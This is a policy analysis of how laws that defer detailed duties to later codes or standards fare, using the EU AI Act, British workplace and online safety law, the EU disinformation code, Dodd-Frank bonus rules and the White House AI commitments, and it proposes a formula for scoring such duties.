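The code on AI-generated content supports Article 50 of the Act. Companies that provide image, audio, video or text generators must add marks that software can detect, and users who publish deepfakes generally have to label them. These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission says more than 180 organisations had signed the code by then. As with the Code, signing is voluntary, and the Commission can write common rules by implementing act if it finds this code inadequate.

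Lawmakers gave some firms more time to add the marks. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* records that the Commission had proposed a grace period until 2 February 2027 for generators already on the market, and that the final law shortened it to 2 December 2026. New generators had to comply from August 2026. Lawmakers justified the extra four months in the preamble as time to adapt without disrupting the market, so they can grant a delay even when the detail is ready.

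| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models | Marking AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail | JTC 21, with national standards bodies | 13 independent experts | A drafting process run by the AI Office |
| When it was due | August 2025 | 2 May 2025 | Before 2 August 2026 |
| When it arrived | Target moved to late 2026 | 10 July 2025 | By 31 July 2026 |
| Original start of the duties | August 2026 and August 2027 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
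| Actual start | December 2027 and August 2028 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for existing generators |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes, once cited | No | No |

### Why lawmakers postponed only the high-risk duties

Three cases are too few to separate every possible cause, but they do show which causes are insufficient on their own.

The choice of drafters affected the speed. The Code's thirteen experts could settle a disagreement by writing a compromise, whereas JTC 21 had to find consensus among its members and then satisfy national bodies. The emergency measures of October 2025 support this explanation. To catch up, CEN and CENELEC gave six drafts to a small group and skipped votes, which made their process more like the Code's. The delay does not show that firms stalled on purpose. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE cited the missing standards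 as a reason to delay the duties, but that is no evidence that its members had slowed the drafting.

Whether rules were postponed seems to have depended more on how much work they required of each firm than on how many firms they covered. The safety chapter's drafters had only a few companies in mind, while the high-risk rules cover many, including small ones that cannot easily interpret a vague requirement. But the marking duties also cover many firms, and they started on time. Marking an image is one task, while the provider of a high-risk system needs risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight.

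Lawmakers also blamed the delay on the slow appointment of national regulators. This cannot fully explain it either, because national regulators share enforcement of the marking rules, and the Commission let those start while warning that enforcement would depend on governments appointing regulators and giving them enough resources.

The lack of detailed standards matters more for some high-risk systems than for others. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. If neither exists, it needs an outside assessor, and governments were slow to approve those too. Without the standards, these manufacturers could therefore have been unable to sell their products.

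This is a good reason to postpone the duties for products, but a weak one for recruitment or credit-rating software, whose providers assess their own systems with or without a standard. The Commission reminded governments that standards are voluntary and that firms can comply without them. Yet lawmakers postponed the duties for such software by 16 months and those for products by only 12.

Politics helps to explain that choice. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission has proposed ten packages to simplify EU law since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) notes that industry had complained about both late standards and the cost of compliance. Publishing the standards would resolve only the first complaint.

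But political pressure does not explain why lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties and not the model duties. European executives had asked for a pause covering both, and the American government had opposed the draft Code. Christoph observed in May 2026 that the Omnibus left the August date for enforcing the model duties unchanged. The most likely explanation is that opponents of the high-risk duties could point to missing standards, while opponents of the model duties could no longer make a similar argument once the Code was out. Lawmakers could have answered that argument with common specifications or a period of lenient enforcement, but they postponed the high-risk duties instead.

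The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, though that duty was not waiting for any standard. The Commission had proposed to lift the duty from firms altogether, and its slides gave as one reason that the wording was vague but still exposed firms to possible fines.

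## What became of deferred duties in other fields

The AI Act's duties are too new to show what deferral does to a law over decades, so the longer-term evidence has to come from other fields. The five cases here include a law that has lasted half a century and a rule that regulators failed to finish. Because the cases were picked for their different outcomes, they cannot show how often a deferred duty gains or loses strength.

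### Workplace safety in Britain

In 1972 a committee chaired by Lord Robens criticised Britain's workplace safety law as a tangle of detailed rules and overlapping inspectorates. Two years later Parliament passed an act based on a general duty for employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable".

In a 1949 case about a coal mine, an English court held that "reasonably practicable" lets an employer leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer could skip a $20 million safeguard against an expected loss of $5 million, but under the British test it would have to show that the difference was grossly disproportionate, and a court might disagree.

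The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* leaves the detail of its general duties to binding regulations and approved codes of practice. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), approves the codes after consultation and with a minister's consent. It can write a code itself or adopt someone else's, and revise one by the same procedure. If no code exists, the general duties still apply.

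Failing to follow an approved code is not an offence in itself, but it can help prove a breach of duty in a criminal trial. Suppose a code tells roofing firms to fit guard rails, and a firm gives its workers harnesses instead. If the prosecution proves that the firm did not follow the code, the court must treat the relevant part of the breach as proved unless the firm shows that the harnesses met the requirement.

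The general duty is hard on employers even without a code. According to Insurance Day's *Defence of reasonable practicability*, a summary of a court ruling, the prosecution has to prove only that conditions at work created a risk of injury, not that the employer breached the duty in some specific way. Under another section of the act, the employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

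The European Commission took Britain to the EU's highest court because it thought the phrase "reasonably practicable" in British law weakened an EU directive on workplace safety, which contained no such limit. The Commission lost in 2007 because it had not shown that the phrase let British employers do less than the directive required.

Deaths at work have fallen a long way since 1974. HSE counted 495 workers killed in 1981 and 126 in 2025/26. Spence asked in *Reflections on Robens* (2022) how much of the long-term improvement the 1974 system could explain. The table gives average yearly changes in injury rates over periods that differ between countries.

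| | Fatal injuries | Non-fatal injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1961 to 1970 | −3.5% | +1.2% |
| Britain under the act, to 2019/20 | −4.8% | −4.0% |
| France | −4.4% | −2.4% |
| Germany | −7.2% | −4.4% |
| Spain | −4.5% | −2.0% |
| United States | −1.1% | −3.0% |

The 88 percent fall in the death rate is weaker evidence for the act than it seems. If the rate had kept falling by 3.5 percent a year, as it did in the 1960s, it would have dropped by about 80 percent over the same 45 years. The actual rate ended up about 40 percent below that trend. This is a real gain, but other rich countries improved about as fast as Britain without the same law. Non-fatal injuries are stronger evidence for the act, because they were rising slightly before it and then fell faster than in most of the countries compared. However, the British series for these injuries starts only in 1986, and reporting in the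 1960s was patchy.

Britain also lost many of its most dangerous jobs. Research for HSE found that reported injury rates fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003, and that the move towards safer occupations would have cut them by about 20 percent on its own, which is some 60 percent of the improvement. Spence answers that other industrial countries went through a similar shift, so it does not explain why Britain did better than most of them on non-fatal injuries.

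Spence concludes that the 1974 system was partly responsible for the fall in injuries, but draws no conclusion about illness. Self-reported stress, depression and anxiety caused by work rose by 131 percent between 1990 and 2019/20, and HSE's *Historical picture* describes the trend in work-related illness as mixed. Spence was HSE's chief statistician, so this is an insider's judgement, though a cautious one. The comparison with other countries is incomplete because Spence assumed that none of them had a system like Britain's and did not examine their laws.

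None of these figures isolates the effect of the approved codes, because the act introduced them together with a general duty, new regulations and a single regulator, whose inspectors can stop dangerous work immediately.

### Online safety in Britain

Parliament gave codes a different legal effect in the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires search engines, and services where users share content, to take proportionate steps against illegal material and to protect children from harmful content. It leaves most of the detail to codes written by Ofcom, the communications regulator.

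Under section 49 of the UK's Online Safety Act, a provider of a regulated user-to-user or search service that takes the measures a code recommends "is to be treated as complying" with the duty in question. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. It protects companies more than a presumption of conformity does, because the section gives Ofcom no way to rebut it. A company may take other measures, but it must then record them and explain how they meet the duty, and Ofcom decides whether they do.

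Critics argue that the safe harbour turns the codes into a cap on what companies do. The Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group, wrote in its *Annex A Volume 2 vs. Volume 4 analysis* that companies have no incentive to go beyond the listed measures, even when their own risk assessments have identified other dangers. In February 2025, eleven organisations complained in 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* that Ofcom's register of risks described how livestreams and disappearing messages expose children to harm, but its codes had no measures for either.

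Suppose a video service finds that strangers use its livestreams to groom children, and no code recommends a measure that would stop them. The service still counts as having met its safety duty if it has taken every recommended measure that applies to it. Ofcom could act if the service had assessed its risks badly, because risk assessment is a separate duty outside the safe harbour, so a service that described the danger accurately but took no further measures would be in a stronger legal position than one that failed to notice it.

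As a remedy, the Network proposed a measure telling every company to address all the risks it had found. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, published with the first codes in December 2024, explains why the regulator refused. The act requires measures to be clear and detailed enough for companies to know what they must do, and proportionate to the risk. Ofcom argued that it could not judge a measure's cost without knowing what the measure would involve. It added that it had no discretion over the safe harbour, which Parliament had created.

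The reply is partly convincing. If following a code guarantees compliance, somebody has to be able to tell whether a company followed it, and a list of specific measures makes that possible. But the same document says that some measures are "general" and leave companies considerable flexibility in carrying them out. A measure on known risks could perhaps have been general too, for instance by requiring a written plan for each serious risk.

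A second version of the complaint is that companies will drop protections they already have. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* warned of a "race to the bottom". Testing that prediction would mean comparing what companies did before and after the codes took effect. Several companies told Ofcom that the safe harbour could instead push them to make unnecessary or even counterproductive changes to be sure of complying.

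Ofcom keeps adding measures to fill the gaps. It consulted on a new set in June 2025, including some for livestreams. On 16 November 2026 the minister for online safety laid one new code and amendments to four existing codes before Parliament (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The changes recommend that services look for previously unidentified child abuse images and ban users who share such material. Ofcom had said in December 2024 that it would propose such bans, so they took almost two years to reach Parliament. Companies that followed the older codes kept their protection in the meantime.

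According to Ofcom, the duties in the Online Safety Act did not take effect until the codes were in force, so their general wording could not be applied while the codes were being drafted. The duties on illegal content began in March 2025, about 17 months after the act became law. In the parliamentary briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects the whole act to be in operation by mid-2027.

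Ofcom reported investigations into nearly 100 services in a roadmap last updated in July 2026 (Ofcom, 2023), and it had collected 104 risk assessments from companies in 2025. But at a House of Lords hearing on 3 November 2026, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Nine months is a short time, and the finding does not show whether the safe harbour, slow compliance or something else was responsible.

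In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026), a lawyer who writes about internet law, finds that nobody is happy with the act. Supporters consider the regulator, Ofcom, slow and timid, while opponents complain that the act's scope is unclear and that lawful content is being removed. Smith thinks the slowness was predictable, because Parliament required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents. Some of the delay comes from safeguards, such as companies' right to respond before Ofcom decides against them.

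### Disinformation in the European Union

At first, the EU's code on disinformation was not based on any legal duty. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others agreed to it in 2018, with encouragement from the European Commission, and promised to act on matters such as fake accounts and the transparency of political advertising. The companies largely wrote their own commitments, and a company that broke one faced only criticism.

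In 2020 the Commission reviewed the code and found that companies applied it unevenly, used different definitions and gave too little information for anyone to measure the results. The next year it published guidance on what a better code should contain. In June 2022, 34 organisations signed a stronger version with 44 commitments and 128 measures. The largest platforms also had to report regularly in a common format.

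By then the EU had agreed the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to public debate and elections. This gave the code a legal fallback it had lacked in 2018. Twitter, under its new owner Elon Musk, left the code in May 2023, three months before these duties started to apply to it. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, replied that the company's legal obligations remained.

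Leaving the code did not exempt X, formerly Twitter, from the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the act for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. But these were breaches of specific duties in the act, so the fine does not show that the Commission could have proved a breach of the general duty to reduce the risks of disinformation.

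In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators accepted the 2022 text as a code of conduct under the act, with effect from 1 July 2025. Following the code can count as evidence that a platform is reducing its risks, but it creates no presumption of compliance. Large platforms must hire independent auditors every year, and the auditors check whether the platforms kept their commitments under the code. According to the act's preamble, the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to join a code when deciding whether a platform broke the law.

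The code's text became stronger and gained more legal weight, but several large platforms accepted fewer of its commitments in 2025 than in 2022. The code allowed each company to choose which commitments to accept, and the subjects these platforms dropped included fact-checking and political advertising. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube.

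Companies may have dropped commitments because audits were about to make breaking them riskier. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive. The companies may also have been responding to American politics. In the same month, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, where no European audit applied. Both audits and politics probably played a part, but the timing doesn't show how much each mattered.

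### Bankers' pay in the United States

Many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on bonuses that rewarded bankers for short-term profits and left others with the later losses. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to ban pay arrangements that encourage "inappropriate risks" at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. Congress did not specify which arrangements those were. It gave six agencies nine months, until April 2011, to write the rule jointly.

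The agencies proposed a rule on time, in spring 2011. It would have required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to hold back half of their executives' bonuses for three years. In 2016 the agencies proposed a stricter version, under which the largest institutions would have held back 60 percent of senior executives' bonuses for four years and been able to reclaim bonuses for seven years after paying them. Some of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again in May 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not join them. By 2025, 14 years after the deadline, the agencies still had not issued a final rule.

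Section 956 had almost no fallback because its ban depended on the regulators' rule, just as the ban on releases in the invented clause depended on a limit nobody had yet set. Bank supervisors could rely on their general powers and on non-binding guidance from 2010, but neither gave them the specific ban Congress had ordered.

The requirement to act jointly worsened the delay, since any one agency could hold up the other five, and their leaders changed with each president. Another section of the same act told the SEC alone to make listed companies reclaim bonuses based on false accounts. The SEC was also very late, but it finished that rule in 2022 without needing any other agency's agreement.

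The missed deadline had no consequence for the agencies or the banks. Industry opposition and changes of government may explain the failure better than the drafting does, but a default rule would have made inaction less attractive to the banks. Congress could, for example, have required banks to defer half of every large bonus for three years, with that rule applying until the agencies agreed on a different one.

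### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. Eight more companies followed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. The companies decided for themselves what each commitment required, and no penalty applied if they broke one.

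*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 companies had done. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For example, it split the commitment on model weights into three questions: whether the company stores them securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

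Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. They initially agreed on 75.6 percent of the decisions, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had only five months to act. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the second group.

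| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

There are two figures for security because different parts of the study imply different scores for Palantir, a data analysis company. The average is 23 percent if Palantir gets full credit and 17 percent if it gets zero. The study's top figure is also misleading, because companies that make no images or audio got full credit for marking them. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84 percent.

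A company could score low without breaking a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. High scores may reflect what companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which helps to sell the models, and Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 for comparison. They recommend that future commitments include reports showing what companies did differently as a result.

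The vaguest promises were the hardest to score. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the text set no minimum. Meta earned the point for its commitment to "protecting children" by working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A company could therefore satisfy a promise with one visible programme, much like the employers in Edelman's studies.

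### What a code does in a dispute

Four of the five cases produced a code or a list of commitments. These documents differ in what happens to companies that follow them and to those that do not.

| Document | If a company follows it | If a company does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act codes | It counts as complying | It must explain its alternative, and Ofcom judges it |
| Approved workplace safety codes | The act gives no guarantee, but following the code is good evidence | In a criminal case, the company must prove that it complied another way |
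| Disinformation code since July 2025 | This is evidence of reducing risk, with no presumption | An unexplained refusal to join may count against it |
| White House commitments | It gains only in reputation | It loses only in reputation |

The differences matter most when a code has missed something. Suppose a company takes every measure in a code but knows of a serious danger that the code does not mention. Under the Online Safety Act, the company has met its safety duty, so the code is close to the most the law requires. Under the 1974 act, a court can still convict the company because the general duty covers dangers that no code describes, so the code is close to a minimum.

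A safe harbour lets small firms that cannot afford lawyers know when they have done enough, and it gives companies a strong reason to adopt the listed measures quickly. Shifting the burden of proof gives less certainty to firms that follow the code, but it puts pressure on those that ignore it, while leaving them free to use a better method if they can show that it works. For a technology whose dangers change faster than a regulator can revise a code, shifting the burden looks safer, because the law still covers dangers that the code omits.

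When a code is only evidence of compliance, its force depends on who has to persuade whom. A regulator with access to a company's records can use such a code effectively, as auditors of the disinformation code may do. The EU's Code for AI models is closer to this kind of code, since following it helps to show compliance but is not conclusive.

### Features that go with later strength

The workplace safety law, which has the best record of the five, had a general duty that applied without any code, a regulator that could finish and revise the detail, and a rule that firms had to justify departing from that detail. Inspectors also visited workplaces without waiting for a lawsuit, which fits Bamberger and Mulligan's argument that open-ended duties need outside pressure. Section 956 and the White House commitments both lacked a working fallback, and neither produced an enforceable rule. The disinformation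 code gained some force once a statute backed it, though companies could still choose which commitments to accept.

The Online Safety Act fits this pattern less neatly. It has a well-resourced regulator, large penalties and codes that grow over time, as defenders of deferral usually want. But its safe harbour can leave known dangers outside the duty until Ofcom writes a measure for them. The legal protection a code gives to those who follow it therefore needs checking separately from who writes and enforces the code.

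These patterns are suggestive at best. The features occurred together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The 1974 act also has a record of five decades, while the Online Safety Act's main duties have applied for less than two years. Measures of success differ too. Workplace safety has injury rates, the White House study counted published evidence, and the disinformation code has no agreed measure of harm. A code could look strong on written commitments and weak on injuries, or the reverse. Only the British workplace figures go back far enough to show a long-term trend in harm.

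## How to score a deferred duty on the day a law passes

When a law leaves the detail of a duty to a later document, a rough numerical estimate helps readers avoid two easy mistakes. One is to count the duty as lost, although its general wording may bind firms from the start and the detail may turn out strict. The other is to count it at full strength, although the detail may be weak, late or never written, and some firms may not follow it.

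### The formula

On the day a law passes, a duty that changes nothing scores 0, and the precise duty that lawmakers could have written instead scores 1. A deferred duty can score above 1, because experts sometimes write stricter detail than the legislature would have.

If somebody writes the detail in time, some firms follow it and others rely on the fallback, so the duty's strength is the average over both groups. If nobody writes it in time, only the fallback applies. Expected strength weights these two outcomes by their chances:

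E = p × [a × F + (1 − a) × B] + (1 − p) × N

- **p** is the chance that somebody writes the detail in time.
- **a** is the share of firms that follow it.
- **F** is the duty's strength for those firms.
- **B** is its strength for firms that stay on the fallback.
- **N** is the strength that remains if nobody writes the detail.

B is usually higher than N, because a regulator can use a finished code as a yardstick even for a firm that rejected it.

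### Two invented examples

Suppose a law requires developers to keep a risk acceptable and leaves the details to a code of practice. The code has a 0.8 chance of arriving in time. If it does, 90 percent of firms follow it and face a duty with a strength of 0.7, while the rest face one with a strength of 0.5. If it doesn't, the general duty has a strength of 0.4.

0.8 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.08 ≈ 0.62

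The 0.7 allows for choices that a code leaves to firms. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), for example, criticises the EU's Code for requiring measurable risk tiers without enough guidance on how to make them work.

In the second example, the detail is a technical standard, and the law suspends the duty until the standard exists. The standard would also give the duty a strength of 0.7, but it has a 0.4 chance of arriving in time.

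0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.28

Doubling the chance of a timely standard from 0.4 to 0.8 would double this score to 0.56. Keeping the chance at 0.4 but adding a general duty worth 0.4 would raise the score to 0.52. Adding one clause when the law passes could therefore raise the score almost as much as doubling the chance of a timely standard.

A fallback of zero is realistic. France passed a law in 2020 on the commercial use of images of children under 16 on online platforms. Most of the scheme is inoperative because the government has still not published the thresholds for its duties, according to the Sénat's *Le bilan annuel de l’application des lois de la session 2024-2025* (2026).

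### Estimating the chance of timely detail

Past laws give a starting estimate of the chance that the detail will be written. The Sénat counted 394 implementing measures required by French laws passed between October 2024 and September 2025. The government had published 66 percent of them by the end of March 2026. The rate was 94 percent for the budget but 30 percent for a law on drug trafficking. It was 50 percent for laws proposed by members of parliament, which suggests that a ministry is less likely to write the detail of a duty it did not ask for.

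*From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee, 2016) examined 390 US statutes that gave the Interior Department power to make rules. Only 41 percent led to even one final rule. The figure was 63 percent when Congress had ordered a rule and 36 percent when it had allowed one. Deadlines seemed to help too, though the estimates are imprecise. But federal agencies missed more than half of their statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, according to *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024).

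A missed deadline can mean a delay or even no rule at all, as Bertelli and Doherty note in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (2019). The Interior Department later issued few of the rules that were missing after three years. By July 2013, by contrast, agencies had finished 38 percent of the Dodd-Frank Act rules whose deadlines had passed, according to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013). By July 2016, the share was 78 percent, according to its *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016). One possible reason for the difference is that Congress had ordered the Dodd-Frank rules, while most of the Interior statutes only permitted rules.

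The scorer therefore has to decide which period the score covers. Suppose that the standard in the second example, if late, is always two years late. Over the first five years, a late standard gives an average strength of three-fifths of 0.7, or 0.42. The expected score for those years is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.42, or about 0.53. The original 0.28 describes only the planned start date.

The record for harmonised standards is discouraging. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) reports that they take an average of six years from start to finish. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* divides this into 1.7 years for the Commission to prepare and adopt its request, 3.1 to 4.4 years for drafting, and 1.2 years for submission and citation. At that speed, the AI standards the Commission requested in 2023 would have gained legal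 effect in 2027 or later, after the first high-risk duties were originally due to start. Even a 0.4 chance of the standards being ready in time would have been a generous estimate for those duties.

### When the precise duty falls behind

A precise duty can become outdated as technology changes. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) write in *GPS-Bench* that rules for frontier AI are often obsolete on arrival, and interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* describes the same danger for rules that are too specific. Neither gives a rate, so the table assumes that the precise duty loses 20 percent of its remaining strength each year. The table compares that duty with the code from the first example under three assumptions about revision.

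| Years after the vote | Precise duty | Code kept in step with technology | Code that loses 10% a year | Code that gains 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

If drafters keep the code up to date, the precise duty falls below it early in the third year. If revisions also tighten the code by 5 percent a year, the precise duty falls below it in the second year. If the code loses 10 percent a year, the crossover takes just over four years, and a code that ages as fast as the precise duty never overtakes it. Drafters may not revise the code regularly. According to the European Commission, most of the harmonised standards now cited in the Official Journal are more than five years old, although age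 alone does not make a standard obsolete.

Because the steady code starts weaker, its cumulative strength stays below the precise duty's for more than four and a half years. If lawmakers revised the precise duty every two years to restore it to full strength, it would never fall below 0.64 and the steady code would never pass it.

This assumes that parliament would have passed the precise duty. If the chance of that was only 50 percent, the duty's expected strength on the day of the vote was 0.5, which is less than the code's. The two are equal when the chance is about 62 percent.

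### Which input matters most

The table shows where an error would change the score most by raising each input by 0.1 while the others stay the same.

| Input raised by 0.1 | Gain for the code | Gain for the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of timely detail (p) | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| Share of firms that follow it (a) | 0.016 | Not used |
| Strength for those firms (F) | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| Strength for other firms (B) | 0.008 | Not used |
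| Strength if nobody writes the detail (N) | 0.020 | 0.060 |

The content of the code matters most in the first example. Campaigners who can improve either the text or the number of signatories would usually do better to work on the text. In the second example, timing matters most, and the fallback matters almost as much.

Changing every input by the same amount can mislead, because some inputs are harder to estimate than others. The chance of timely detail varies widely between laws. Of the 34 French laws that needed implementing measures, 14 had received all of them and eight had received none. The rate was 0.30 for the drug trafficking law and 0.94 for the budget. Raising the chance of timely detail from 0.30 to 0.94 increases the code's score only from 0.48 to 0.66, but increases the standard's from 0.21 to 0.66.

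The share of firms in the formula should be weighted by risk, because some firms create more risk than others. The EU's Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), but that count gives small companies the same weight as the largest developers. If the firms that refuse a code account for half the risk, the share should be 0.5, and the first example's score falls to 0.56.

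### The spread of outcomes

The average does not show how far apart the possible outcomes are. In the first example, the duty ends up at 0.68 or 0.4. In the second, it ends up at 0.7 or 0, though the average is 0.28. Someone who fears a single catastrophic release should prefer a duty certain to score 0.28, because a strong rule next year cannot undo harm that happens while there is no rule. But if a duty that weak would not stop anything dangerous, the uncertain standard is the better choice because it has a chance of working.

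Failures can also share a cause. A staff shortage like the AI Office's can both delay a regulator's guidance and weaken its enforcement. Suppose the regulator in the first example is equally likely to be well staffed or short of staff. With enough staff, the chance of a timely code is 0.95 and all three strengths are 0.2 higher than before. With too few, the chance is 0.65 and all three are 0.2 lower. The duty's expected strength is then 0.87 with a well-staffed regulator and 0.38 with a short-staffed one, though the average is still 0.62.

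The same problem affects a law with many deferred duties. If ten duties each need a standard that has a 40 percent chance of arriving in time, and the standards are independent of each other, the chance that none arrives in time is about 0.6 percent. If one committee writes all ten and they either all arrive in time or all miss the deadline, that chance is 60 percent. The ten separate scores add up to 2.8 in both cases.

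A single decision can delay many measures at once. In October 2025 the European Commission announced that it would not adopt "non-essential" detailed measures under EU financial laws before October 2027 (*De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation*, 2025). The decision covered 115 of 430 expected measures (Roux, *Cleanup of EU financial services implementing texts begins*, 2025). Anyone who had treated those 115 measures as independent would have thought it almost impossible for all of them to be delayed together.

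### When to revise the score

A score from the day of the vote soon goes out of date. The table follows the code from the first example through four later events, again with invented numbers. Each row starts from the inputs in the row above.

| Event | Inputs to revise | What happens in the example | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | p becomes 1, and the text replaces the guess about F | The code is as strong as expected | 0.68 |
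| Signature | a, weighted by risk | Firms with 70% of the risk sign | 0.64 |
| First enforcement | F and B | The regulator accepts weak documents, so both fall by 0.2 | 0.44 |
| First revision | F and the yearly rate of gain or loss | Drafters add a stricter limit, so F rises by 0.1 | 0.51 |

A scorer has reason to read the deferred detail once it is published, because it can weaken the law. The Sénat describes a French tax instruction that narrowed a new law against dividend tax fraud. The government rewrote the instruction after the Sénat's finance committee examined it. A scorer who had noted only that the original instruction existed would have raised the score when the law had been narrowed.

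Smaller events between these four also count. A missed deadline lowers the chance of timely detail, and an early draft raises it. Uuk reports, for example, that in November 2026 the Commission was consulting on a template for assessing how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights, more than a year before the duty to do so starts. At the enforcement stage, the AI Office's first requests for information, which Mätzler describes, are evidence that it is active, but an order to tighten a company's risk limit would justify a much larger change to F.

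On the day the law passes, scorers should write down each input and the reason for it. After that, they should change an input only when an event bears on it. Otherwise, someone who disliked the law from the start can treat every delay as proof of failure and every published document as a formality.

### What the numbers hide

People can agree on every fact about a law and still disagree about how strong it is. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores what a country's policies provide on paper and does not estimate enforcement or results. It also argues that legal force should be assessed separately from clarity, resources and implementation. Le and colleagues instead test predictions of whether a policy helps or harms each group it affects, so a rule that protects job applicants may count as a harm to employers.

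One scorer might give F a value of 0.7 because the code's text covers most of what a precise duty would have required. Another might give the same code 0.3 because a regulator could rarely prove a breach. A third might want to measure the harm prevented, but there is no data on that for a new law. The three dimensions of legalisation would not determine which meaning of F to use, because they leave out how much a duty demands. Scorers need to choose one meaning and keep it for every input, including the value of 1 for the precise duty.

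The structure of a model also affects its results. *The Fiscal and Economic Implications of Green Mandates* (2026), which covers policy forecasts, warns that policymakers may be unable to tell whether a predicted effect comes from the policy or the model. The formula here treats detail as either on time or missing, and lets strong firms offset weak ones. A model that scored each law by its least careful firm could rank the laws differently.

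Two decimal places also suggest more accuracy than the inputs support. If the chance of a timely code could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, and F from 0.5 to 0.8, the first example's score runs from 0.46 to 0.73. That range rules out both 0 and 1, but it doesn't show that the code is better than a rival bill that scores 0.55.
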